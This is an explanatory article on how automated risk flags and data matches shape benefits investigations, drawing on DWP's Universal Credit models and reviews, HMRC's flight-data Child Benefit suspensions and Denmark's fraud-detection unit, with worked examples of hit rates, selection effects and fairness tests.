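# How automated flags shape benefits investigations when officials make the final decision

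## How a flag becomes a benefits investigation

Government agencies that pay benefits have to find the payments that are wrong. Some claimants lie, some forget to report a change in their lives, and officials make mistakes. No large agency has the staff to check every claim, so many use software to flag the claims that look most likely to be wrong. An official (a caseworker, reviewer or investigator) then looks at the flagged claim and decides what happens to the payment.

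A recommendation-only system is software that suggests which claims to check but has no formal power to change a payment. Agencies tend to stress that a person makes the decision. This is usually accurate, but by the time the official opens the file, the flag may already have determined whose claim is reviewed and whether the claimant is still being paid.

Britain has one of the better-documented examples. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) serves around 23 million people and paid out £309.5 billion in 2025-26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Its main working-age benefit is Universal Credit, a monthly payment that depends on earnings, rent, savings and who else lives in the home.

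### Why agencies flag claims

The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) put overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, for the year to March 2026. For Universal Credit the rate was 8.5%, down from 14.7% in 2021-22. These figures include both fraud and honest error. In the United States, Thomas (2026), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, told a congressional subcommittee that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. That range covers all federal programmes, and its width suggests that fraud is hard to measure.

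Some flags come close to proving that a payment is improper. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay system, for example, compares payments with death records and other data. The Treasury attributes $109 million in net benefits to its first year of access to the full death data.

Staff are also in short supply. In 2022 DWP began Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing Universal Credit claims to find and fix incorrect payments. The programme started with seven agents. By March 2025 the department was aiming for 5,930, some of them employed by a contractor, and agents completed 923,630 reviews in 2024-25, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). If the selection of claims works, agents find more errors for the same effort, and fewer people with correct claims are checked.

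Agencies also emphasize that a person makes the final decision. Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that the department's models only guided decisions, as The Stack reported in *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Thomas likewise called a "human in the loop" vital for overseeing the data and the process.

### One claim, from data to appeal

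Suppose a claimant works part-time in a shop, rents a flat and has a savings account. The process starts without any action from her, using records of what she told DWP when she claimed and of her earnings, which the tax authority sends automatically. Using 51 freedom of information requests, Currie and Spring found in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025) that DWP also has data-sharing agreements with other public agencies, a credit reference agency and banks. Her payment does not change at this stage, but the records can already contain mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that auditors visiting a DWP service centre saw that staff could type an address in several formats, which made it harder to match different records for the same claimant.

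Software then goes through the records. A data match compares what she declared with what another organisation holds, and raises a flag if, say, her bank balance is higher than the savings she reported. A fixed rule looks for a pattern that staff defined in advance. A statistical model uses the features that went along with fraud or error in past claims to give her claim a risk score, a number estimating how likely it is to be wrong. A mismatch is a fact about her own records, even if it has an innocent explanation, whereas a risk score depends on how other people's claims turned out.

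Somebody has to set the cut-off at which a score becomes a flag, and they choose it with staffing and money in mind. Agencies that use fixed rules make a similar choice about which rules to run. *Targeted Case Review* (June 2022), a paper for the Universal Credit Programme Board, set out a plan to test cases picked by the risk rules against random cases "to find the most lucrative". By that criterion, a claim with a probable small error can rank below one with a less probable large error.

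A flagged claim joins a queue, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assigns it to an agent. The queue also includes some claims that DWP has picked at random to check for new types of error. Payments may continue or stop while the claimant waits. Stevens's *Risky business* describes claimants whose benefits DWP suspended for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk.

At the next stage, an official contacts the claimant and goes through the claim. In a Targeted Case Review, the agent follows a three-stage process and can arrange extra support or pause the review if, for example, the claimant is in hospital. The review can still be an ordeal. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. It covered her lodger's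 rent and the service charges on her flat, and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. A complaints body found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges and awarded her £250. DWP opened a new review within three months, although it is meant to wait six. It opened another in November 2026, after her doctor had warned that the reviews were damaging her mental health.

One case doesn't show how often this happens, and research on claimants' experience has barely begun. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) describe their 22 interviews with reviewed claimants as part of the first empirical study of the scheme. They raise serious questions about whether the scheme can follow fair process as it grows.

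After the check, the official decides whether to leave the payment alone, raise it, cut it, or ask for past overpayments back. A claim counted as "incorrect" in DWP's statistics may be one where the claimant was getting too little. If officials suspect fraud, the case can go to investigators and may end in criminal sanctions. People make mistakes at this stage too. *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (Civil Service World, August 2026) reports that the department withdrew almost 200 non-criminal fines from 2023 to 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence".

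If the shop worker disagrees with the decision, she can ask the department to look at it again and then appeal to a tribunal. The journal, the online message log that claimants use to deal with DWP, complicates the first step. The charity Child Poverty Action Group found that it had no specific function for marking a message as a request to revise a decision (*You reap what you code*, 2023). If the official finds that her payment was right, she has no new decision to appeal, however long the check took.

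### Base rates, hit rates and false positives

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong. The base rate, which is the share of all claims that are in fact wrong, is 10%. A model scores every claim, and the agency sets a cut-off that flags 200 of them. Officials check those 200 and find 60 wrong. The hit rate, which is the share of flagged claims that officials find to be wrong, is 30%, three times what checking at random would give. The other 140 flagged claims are false positives, meaning correct claims that the system flagged. The remaining 40 wrong claims go through unflagged.

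The 140 false positives make up 70% of the flagged claims but only about 16% of the 900 correct claims, so the system's critics and defenders can both cite accurate figures. These figures change with the cut-off. If the agency flags only the 50 highest-scoring claims and 25 of those claims are wrong, the hit rate rises to 50% and the false positives fall to 25, but the system misses 75 wrong claims instead of 40. The agency can find these missed claims only if it also checks some unflagged claims.

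Every year, a specialist DWP team checks a random sample of claims, and the results are used for the estimates in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. For 2024-25, agents found something wrong in 20% of Targeted Case Reviews, while the random sample had a hit rate of 24%, so at face value the targeting did worse than random selection.

The department told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not really comparable, since the random sample counts any error of 10p or more and the reviews target larger ones. The objection is reasonable and might account for the whole gap. DWP could test this, because it already puts some randomly chosen claims through the same review process.

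The programme's hit rate fell from 32% in 2022-23 to 24% in 2023-24 and then to 20%, as the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to over 900,000 a year. The department had at one point assumed the rate would stay at about 30%, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. In 2024-25, about 736,000 reviews found nothing to correct. Some of those cases were selected at random, so they were not false positives, but the claimants still went through a review.

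DWP estimates that the programme's reviews saved £1.17 billion up to March 2025, more than the £447 million earmarked for it over roughly the same period. The savings figure includes an estimate of how long each overpayment would have continued undetected, and only £581 million of it had shown up in spending by that date.

### Three ways to connect software to a payment

How much it means that "a person decides" depends on the way the agency has wired the software to the money.

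In an automatic system, the software's output directly changes the payment or creates the debt. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a person's annual income across the year's fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and raised a debt from the difference unless they could disprove it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

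In an advisory system, the software flags a claim, and an official who can see the flag decides what to do. DWP staff work roughly this way when they interview a claimant about a data match. They know what the computer found and begin the interview with it.

In a queue-filling system, the software only ranks claims or chooses which ones reach an official, who then judges each claim without seeing a score. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against a first payment, comes close to this because caseworkers do not see the risk score or know whether the model sent them the case.

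Advisory and queue-filling systems both only make recommendations. Queue-filling probably influences the official's judgement less, since it gives them no score to rely on. But the software then chooses whom officials look at, and no official makes that choice case by case. Agencies can also add other measures to these systems. The advances model, for example, comes with a pause on the payment until a caseworker responds, so the claimant is affected before any person has judged the claim.

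### What "directly" leaves out

What an official statement about AI means depends on these distinctions. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what share officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied on 22 October, in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the figures. The rest of her answer covered extra counter-fraud staff, savings targets and the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews.

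Her sentence can be true even though the advances model had been sending high-risk requests to caseworkers since May 2022, because it sent them for a review, which DWP treats as separate from a fraud investigation. If the caseworker then suspects fraud and passes the case on, the caseworker has made the referral. The sentence would be much harder to defend without the word "directly", or with "review" in place of "fraud investigation". A reader who did not know the difference between a review and a fraud investigation could easily conclude that no AI model affects whose claim gets checked.

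Four weeks later, on 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department said that AI would only help to select cases and that staff would make all the decisions. Until then, it had selected claims for review using fixed rules and random selection. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had publicly listed four further models in development. One was meant to help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, and it may well be the model being tested.

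The test is consistent with the minister's answer. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a payment is accurate, and it leads to a fraud investigation only if an official refers the case for one. The model would still determine whether a claimant hears from a reviewer.

A recommendation with no formal power can affect what happens to claimants by five routes:

1. Selection: officials find errors only in the claims they check, so the flag determines whose errors can come to light.
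2. Default consequences: a flag can suspend or end a payment unless somebody steps in to prevent it.
3. Deference: an official who knows that the computer picked out a claim may look less hard for evidence that the claim is correct.
4. Workload and blame: an official with a long queue, a target to meet and a fear of clearing a fraudster has reasons to go along with the flag, whatever the file shows.
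5. Feedback: agencies use the results of past checks to build and adjust their systems, so earlier choices about whom to check influence later ones.

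## Who gets investigated: the effect of selection

Even if officials cleared every correct claim they opened and corrected every wrong one, the choice of which claims to investigate would still determine who has to repay money, because officials can judge only the claims sent to them.

A claimant's chance of a sanction (here, any cut, repayment demand or penalty) is the product of two chances:

chance of a sanction = chance of being flagged × chance of a sanction once flagged

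Officials control only the chance that a flagged claim leads to a sanction. If they judged perfectly, they would sanction every wrong claim that was flagged and no correct ones. Two people who made the same mistake would then face different outcomes only if the system flagged one and missed the other, so improving officials' judgement cannot even out their chances of a sanction. Claims that reach officials in other ways, such as through a neighbour's tip, need a similar but separate calculation.

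Review also works in only one direction: it removes false positives but cannot find the wrong claims that the system left unflagged.

### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose an agency pays two groups of 50,000 claimants each, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. Its system flags 3,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B. Officials check every flagged claim without error and find that 30% of those from each group are wrong.

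| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong claims | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Flagged claims | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims that officials find | 900 | 300 |
| Correct claimants under investigation | 2,100 | 700 |
| Wrong claims that nobody sees | 1,600 | 2,200 |

The chance of a sanction is 6% × 30% = 1.8% in group A and 2% × 30% = 0.6% in group B. Officials find 36% of the wrong claims in group A and 12% in group B. Group A has half of all wrong claims but three quarters of those that officials find, so anyone who looked only at sanctions would conclude that its members break the rules more often.

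The system is still much better than chance at finding errors. If the agency checked 4,000 claims at random, officials would find only 200 wrong ones instead of 1,200, and they would investigate 3,800 correct claimants instead of 2,800. Correct claimants in Group A would be investigated slightly less often (1,900 instead of 2,100), but those in Group B would be investigated much more often (1,900 instead of 700).

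How unevenly groups are selected for investigation depends partly on how many claims the agency can check. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse ranking systems used to allocate scarce public services. They assume that everyone within a priority category has the same chance of receiving the service, which rules out bias inside the categories. Groups still have different chances if they are spread unevenly across the categories, and the ratio between those chances can grow without limit as resources shrink.

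The same arithmetic applies when investigators' time is limited. If the agency in the example could check 52,000 claims, it would take the 4,000 flagged ones and half of the rest. It would then check 53% of group A and 51% of group B, and the threefold gap would almost vanish. If it could check only 500 and the top 500 all came from group A, it would check 1% of group A and nobody in group B, a gap of only one percentage point. Whether the ratio or the percentage-point gap matters more depends on whether the concern is unequal treatment or the number of people it affects.

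### The errors that selection leaves out

Random samples show how much targeted checks miss. In 2024-25 DWP recorded £1.35 billion of new Universal Credit overpayments against named claimants, while its random sample implied a total of about £6.35 billion. The two figures don't cover exactly the same payments, but most of the gap is overpaid money that DWP hasn't traced to particular claimants.

The method of selection also affects which kinds of error investigators find. The United States requires each state to measure its error rate in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, by auditing a random sample of cases. Many states separately use predictive models to choose which cases staff should check. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits themselves.

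Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used the audit data to simulate two ways of choosing what to check before a payment goes out. A risk model ranks whole cases by their probability of error but doesn't show where in the case the error might be. A generative AI tool would read the documents and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages a caseworker mistyped from a payslip, but it could not flag a job the household never mentioned. A state that relied only on this tool would therefore find mistakes in handling the information it had but miss most concealed income.

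Under the main assumptions, review using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review using both methods. This ratio depends heavily on how well the AI tool would work. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right, but described the technology as largely unproven for this job.

### How the Universal Credit advances model works

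The best-documented British case is DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. DWP once required every applicant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. When it opened online applications, fraudsters exploited the change. Auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in roughly the first 18 months, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). DWP responded with new controls, including the model.

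The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the tool as a "supervised binary classifier". DWP trained it on past advance requests with known outcomes to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a caseworker, which delays payment.

The caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end the underlying Universal Credit claim. DWP does not disclose how widely it uses the model or the details of its training data, saying this information could help fraudsters. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

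DWP also sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged, so they have less reason to assume that everything in the queue is suspicious. Officials don't usually see unflagged claims, so the sample also gives DWP a way to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also uses the sample to measure the model's performance. The fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in high-risk requests as in a random sample. According to the assessment, that sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but the ratio could not exceed two if half of the sample were high risk. DWP must therefore have weighted the results or taken the same fraction of each category.

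A ratio of 2.9 doesn't show how many referrals were false positives. In July 2025, an MP asked whether DWP collects data on false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools". According to the UK Parliament record, the minister Andrew Western replied that DWP does not use that term and mentioned the fairness assessment. The assessment gives neither a hit rate nor a count of false positives.

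DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in 2024-25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, the model's hit rate would be about 22%, meaning nearly four in five referrals would be false positives. With less fraud, the hit rate would be lower. This is only a rough guide, because DWP's estimate covers money it paid out, while the model scores requests before payment.

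### What the model has saved

In three years, caseworkers rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk. In a letter quoted by Trendall, Sir Peter Schofield told MPs that this had directly saved less than £5 million. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million for 2022-23 to 2024-25, or about £630 per rejected request. DWP has no estimate of the model's cost because it can't separate this from its wider spending on data analytics.

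The savings are relatively small. The rejections number about 2,300 a year, whereas DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. Universal Credit overpayments of all kinds reached £6.7 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

DWP has said that the model contributed to more than halving the scale of advances fraud. Schofield's letter suggests that most of the reduction had other causes, since he wrote that improvements to DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented a "considerably larger" amount. DWP's estimate of annual advances fraud had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million by 2021-22, before the model began flagging requests in May 2022. The 2024-25 estimate of zero to £60 million overlaps with that range, so it is hard to say how much fraud fell while the model was running.

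Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the limited savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP argues that doing nothing would invite theft, while demanding full evidence from everyone would burden every honest applicant. That is a good argument for targeting checks in general, but whether this model is worth having depends on what it adds to the other controls, which DWP has not shown.

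### Who the model refers

For its fairness assessment, DWP examined requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It calculated how likely the model was to refer each group's requests, relative to a comparison group's. It then calculated how likely caseworkers were to reject each group's referred requests, again relative to the comparison group's. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same chance of referral or rejection. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

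The last column is the product of the two values, as in the formula at the start of this section. It is the group's relative chance of having a request both referred by the model and rejected by a caseworker.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Rejection once referred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
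| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred, but caseworkers rejected referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. Almost all of the difference in rejections therefore came from the selection of requests for referral.

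The figure of 49 for the oldest group needs caution because most people over 65 can't claim Universal Credit, and the group made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more informative. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often, and caseworkers rejected the referred ones little more than half as often, so honest applicants in that age group were over 2.8 times as likely to go through a needless check. The delay was usually short, with a median of one day for requests that caseworkers approved, but the applicants also had to find extra evidence.

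DWP accepted that for claimants over 44 the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but concluded there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using it.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. The department requires equality data for at least 70% of a group before it runs the analysis, and too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and disability. Trendall quotes evidence from Amnesty International, which argued that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

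An earlier internal analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, had also found disparities. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that they related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

### Why equal rejection rates don't settle the matter

The 0.97 for non-UK nationals does not by itself show that the model treated them fairly. That inference relies on an outcome test, which economists have used to look for discrimination in police searches and lending. If an agency investigates one group on weaker grounds than another, a larger share of that group's investigations should find nothing wrong. A lower hit rate therefore suggests that the agency required less evidence to investigate that group, and equal hit rates suggest that it required the same evidence for both.

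The test has a well-known flaw called inframarginality. The bar is the lowest level of risk at which a claim gets flagged, whereas the hit rate is an average over all flagged claims, including those far above the bar.

The two-group example shows how this can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that of the 3,000 flagged claims in group A, 1,500 have a 50% chance of being wrong and 1,500 have a 10% chance. Officials find 750 + 150 = 900 wrong claims. All 1,000 flagged claims in group B have a 30% chance, so officials find 300. The hit rate is 30% in both groups, yet the system flagged claims in group A with a 10% chance of being wrong and may have ignored claims in group B with a 25% chance. If the agency replaced the 1,500 group A claims at 10% with 1,500 group B claims at 25%, officials would find 1,425 wrong claims in total instead of 1,200.

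The test can also wrongly indicate bias. Suppose the agency flags every claim with a risk of 20% or more. If half of group A's flagged claims have a 60% risk and the other half have a 20% risk, group A's hit rate is 40%. If all of group B's flagged claims have a 20% risk, group B's hit rate is 20%. The test would suggest that the agency was harder on group B, although it applied the same threshold to everyone.

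The advances model applies the same cut-off to every request, but if it overestimates the risk for one group, a request from that group can cross the cut-off with a lower true risk than a request from another group would need. This can happen even if the model never uses the characteristic that defines the group, because other details of a claim may be associated with that characteristic.

That distinction matters for a decision by the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed the IMA classified information and satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the matter and concluded that EU citizens with rights under the withdrawal agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage. Leaving nationality out of the model does not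 by itself support that conclusion, since non-UK nationals as a whole were still 2.27 times as likely to be referred. DWP did not publish separate figures for EU citizens.

The equal rejection rates make it less likely that the model was sending caseworkers a large number of especially weak cases from non-UK nationals. If only half as many of those referrals had ended in rejection, the case against the model would be much stronger, as it is for people aged 55 to 65.

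However, DWP counts every rejected request as a correct referral. If people who have recently moved to Britain find it harder to produce the right documents, or if caseworkers are stricter with them, their rejection rate could match that of UK nationals even though a smaller share of them had committed fraud. Equal rejection rates also don't spare honest applicants from delays, and non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to have a legitimate request held up by the model.

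DWP's own test is looser than an outcome test. It treats a result as "good" if the referral and rejection figures move in the same direction, on the grounds that referrals then match the amount of fraud in the group. This is partly reasonable, because both figures will often be higher for a group with more fraud. But the rejection figure covers only requests the model already selected, so it can't show how common fraud is in the whole group.

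The result for couples shows how lenient this test is. The model referred couples' requests almost as often as single claimants' requests, but caseworkers rejected the referred ones only a quarter as often. DWP classed this as a good outcome because both ratios were below 1. Under an outcome test, the same result would be a warning that the model refers too many couples. Inframarginality could explain part of the gap, but only if a large share of single claimants' requests were far above the cut-off.

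The random sample of low-risk requests could help settle the question. Together with the results for high-risk requests, it would let DWP estimate how common fraud is among UK nationals' requests and among non-UK nationals' requests. If fraud were 2.27 times as common among non-UK nationals, the difference in referrals would match the difference in fraud. If it were equally common, the model would be catching a much larger share of the fraud in one group than in the other, as in the two-group example. The published assessment uses the sample only to measure the model's overall performance. One year's sample may be too small to split by nationality, but DWP could combine several years.

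All these figures predate the promised retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would describe the changes in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September.

### Denmark's 8%

Denmark uses data to select benefit cases on a larger scale. The data mining unit at its Public Benefits Administration uses models that draw on data including tax, housing, family and travel records. In 2022 the unit selected nearly 50,000 cases, and about 4,000 of them (8%) led to "some form of punishment", according to an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports.

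The investigation describes the other 92% as innocent. That fits the figures if it means innocent of fraud, but some of those claims may have contained honest mistakes that officials corrected without a penalty. The 8% is therefore not comparable with the 20% hit rate of Britain's Targeted Case Reviews, which counts any incorrect payment.

The 8% figure also doesn't show how much better than chance the unit is at selecting cases, because there is no random sample to compare it with. Estimates of the underlying fraud rate vary widely. KMD, a Danish IT company, suggested in 2011 that up to 5% of welfare payments were fraudulent, which some academics disputed, while an estimate for France put fraud at 0.39% of benefits paid. If 5% of randomly chosen cases would have led to punishment, the unit's selection was only slightly better than chance, but if 0.39% would have, it was about twenty times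 better. This comparison is rough because the estimates are shares of payments, while the 8% is a share of cases.

The unit recovered €23.1 million from the cases where it found wrongdoing, against an annual budget of €3.1 million. Comparing the two figures overstates the return, because the budget covers only the unit and local investigators do much of the checking.

Annika Jacobsen, who ran the unit, argued that its methods were fairer than the alternatives. She said anonymous tips are unreliable and random checks burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect. Her critics point out that one model, which looks for links to countries outside the EU, uses a person's nationality and whether they or their relatives have ever emigrated. Jacobsen replied that nationality was only one of many variables, and that this model flagged people only if they also lived at a "suspicious address" and it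 could find no connection to Denmark.

Many cases in Denmark are still selected without her models. In 2017, 26% of the cases that local fraud officials chose to investigate came from the unit, 14% from anonymous tips, and nearly half from the officials' own leads. In Copenhagen the unit's share was only 13%. Morten Bruun Jonassen, who leads the city's control team, said he opened more cases after tips from schools and social workers. Relying on those tips is also a form of selection, and they are more likely to concern families who already have a lot of contact with public services.

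## What a flag sets off before anyone decides

Many agencies attach default consequences to a flag. Typically the agency suspends the payment, asks for evidence, sets a deadline and ends the claim if no reply comes. An agency could instead leave the payment unchanged until an official has finished checking. A flagged claimant whose claim is correct would then face some worry and lost time, but would lose no money.

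These steps shift the burden of proof to the claimant. Before the flag, the agency needs a reason to stop paying, but afterwards the claimant has to show why the payments should continue, using documents the agency specifies. If she misses the deadline, her case can close without any official judging whether she met the conditions for the benefit.

A flagged claimant whose claim is correct can therefore lose it in two ways:

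chance of losing a correct claim = chance of no reply + (chance of a reply × chance that the official rejects the evidence)

Suppose an agency flags 1,000 correct claims. A hundred claimants don't reply, perhaps because they have moved or are in hospital, and their benefit is stopped. The other 900 reply, but officials wrongly reject the evidence from 45 of them, so 145 people in total lose a benefit they were entitled to. Even if officials judged every reply correctly, the 100 people who didn't reply would still lose their benefit.

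Agencies can hardly avoid having some default for when a claimant doesn't respond. Without one, a fraudster could keep the money by ignoring the agency's letters, and an agency may never recover what it pays to someone who has left the country. It is harder to decide how strong a flag should be before it stops a payment, and how much time to give the claimant first.

### Flight records as evidence of emigration

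In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because of a data match. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once a claim has started, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. If the parents emigrate and don't report it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC originally estimated that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year this way, out of £270 million in overpayments of all kinds.

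To find these families, HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. This was data matching with a fixed rule, without machine learning or risk scores.

The records had known gaps. Airlines collect passengers' details before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute can look the same as someone who flew. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office systems used for data sharing did not hold the data on people arriving. Because the match covered only flights, a family that flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland across the land border.

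The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

### The employment check that HMRC removed

Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested the match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before HMRC contacted anyone, experienced compliance staff searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records, for signs that the claimant had kept a job in the UK. This took some judgement, because a payroll entry might come from an occupational pension or an international employer and be weak evidence of where the person lived.

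The check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, and those families kept receiving payments. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and eventually found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC saw the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But even in the pilot, it suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the full rollout, which began in August 2025. They weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process, when the family would already have lost its payments. Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme.

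HMRC and ministers gave different explanations for the change. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament that the check had been "inadvertently omitted" (*Child Benefit*, 2025). In January 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that staff had moved it to streamline the operation (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Five months later, the National Audit Office reported that HMRC had named staffing as the main reason.

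The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A match could therefore refer to an absence that had ended years earlier, in some cases before the child was born.

### Suspended first, questioned afterwards

HMRC suspended each family's payments when it opened the enquiry and gave them a month to send evidence. It suspended payments first to protect public funds and as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

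Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area (EEA) received a 14-page letter with 73 questions: 32 about the claimant and child, 27 about the claimant's partner, and 14 about whether the family habitually lived in the UK. HMRC had lengthened the form because some people who move to EEA countries keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and it had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to confirm this. But it sent the form to all EEA travellers, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. HMRC believes most of the claimants received this version but could not give the National Audit Office a number.

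Depending on the form, HMRC asked for documents such as payslips, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school, medical records and tickets for the journey home. People who had never left could not provide tickets home. The Detail describes one mother who didn't board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that advice groups later suggested HMRC simply ask people whether they had travelled.

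HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden". It argued that this was better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. Asking everyone would have involved far more people, but HMRC could have done it without suspending anyone's payments first.

The one-month deadline also meant HMRC learned about its mistakes late. It opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and over 5,000 in the week of 20 October. Nearly 14,000 enquiries, more than half the total, began in the three weeks from 6 October. HMRC realised something was wrong around mid-October, when most of those families still had time to reply. The first clear sign was the number of people phoning.

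HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants. More than 14,000 further matches had passed its remaining checks and were still queued.

It then apologised, gave people another four weeks to respond, and let them confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. It also trained the new staff to do a simplified PAYE check, which took a few weeks' preparation and cleared 5,327 claimants by mid-November.

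HMRC could not calculate how long families waited on average to get their payments back. By mid-November it had finished 76% of its enquiries into families it eventually found eligible, and by the end of December it had finished 93%. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026-27 rates. HMRC later paid the missing money, but families didn't have it for bills due while their payments were suspended.

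By April 2026 HMRC had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. This low figure, which HMRC cited when discussing claimants' experience, is weak evidence that few people suffered, because claimants had to come forward and show financial loss or distress to receive anything. This requirement again put the burden of proof on them.

### What the staff decided

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate the decisions to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance, and interpreted claimants' evidence before making a final decision. Marks had written in November 2025 that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement", as quoted in a summary of correspondence published by the Treasury Committee (2025).

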